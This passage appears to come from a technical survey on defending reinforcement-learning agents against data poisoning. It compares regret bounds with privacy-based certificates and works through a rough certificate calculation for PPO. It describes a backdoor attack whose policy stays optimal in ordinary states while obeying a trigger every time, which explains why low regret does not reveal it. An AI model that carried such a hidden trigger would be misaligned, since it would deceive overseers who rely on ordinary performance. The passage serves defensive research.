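again up to logarithmic factors. The dedicated algorithms have better constants, and Wei and colleagues' doesn't need to know the amount of corruption. But low regret is no protection against a backdoor. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the policy their attack aims for is still optimal in all ordinary states, so it can have no regret there and obey the trigger every time. Joint privacy protects the final policy as a whole, so it also limits how much k users can raise the probability that the policy obeys a trigger.

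### Deep online agents

No privacy-based poisoning certificate for a deep online agent appears to have been published as of October 2026. The certificates of Liu and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues are for offline data, and PUCB needs a separate counter for every combination of state and action. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) mentions recent work by He and Zhou on joint privacy with general function approximation, but that work is a theoretical treatment of regret and privacy and does not compute a certificate.

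As a rough example of such a certificate, consider PPO, which uses each episode for one update and then discards it. Suppose the learner clips each episode's whole contribution and adds noise to the sum, with a standard deviation of ten clipping lengths in each weight. Replacing an episode moves the sum by at most two clipping lengths, or 0.2 standard deviations. If k replaced episodes fall in k different updates, the total shift is at most 0.2√k, and an action that wins 90% to 10% is safe up to k = 41. If they all fall in the same update, the shift is at most 0.2k and the limit is 6. But in a network with a million weights, the noise vector would be about 10,000 clipping lengths long, so each update would need at least 10,000 episodes with contributions in the same direction for the signal to match the noise.

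Those percentages are also harder to obtain than in offline learning. An online provider has seen only one path through each user's tree, and retraining the policy would require the responses along other paths. The provider can generate those responses in a simulator, but with real patients it would have to rerun the whole trial for every vote.
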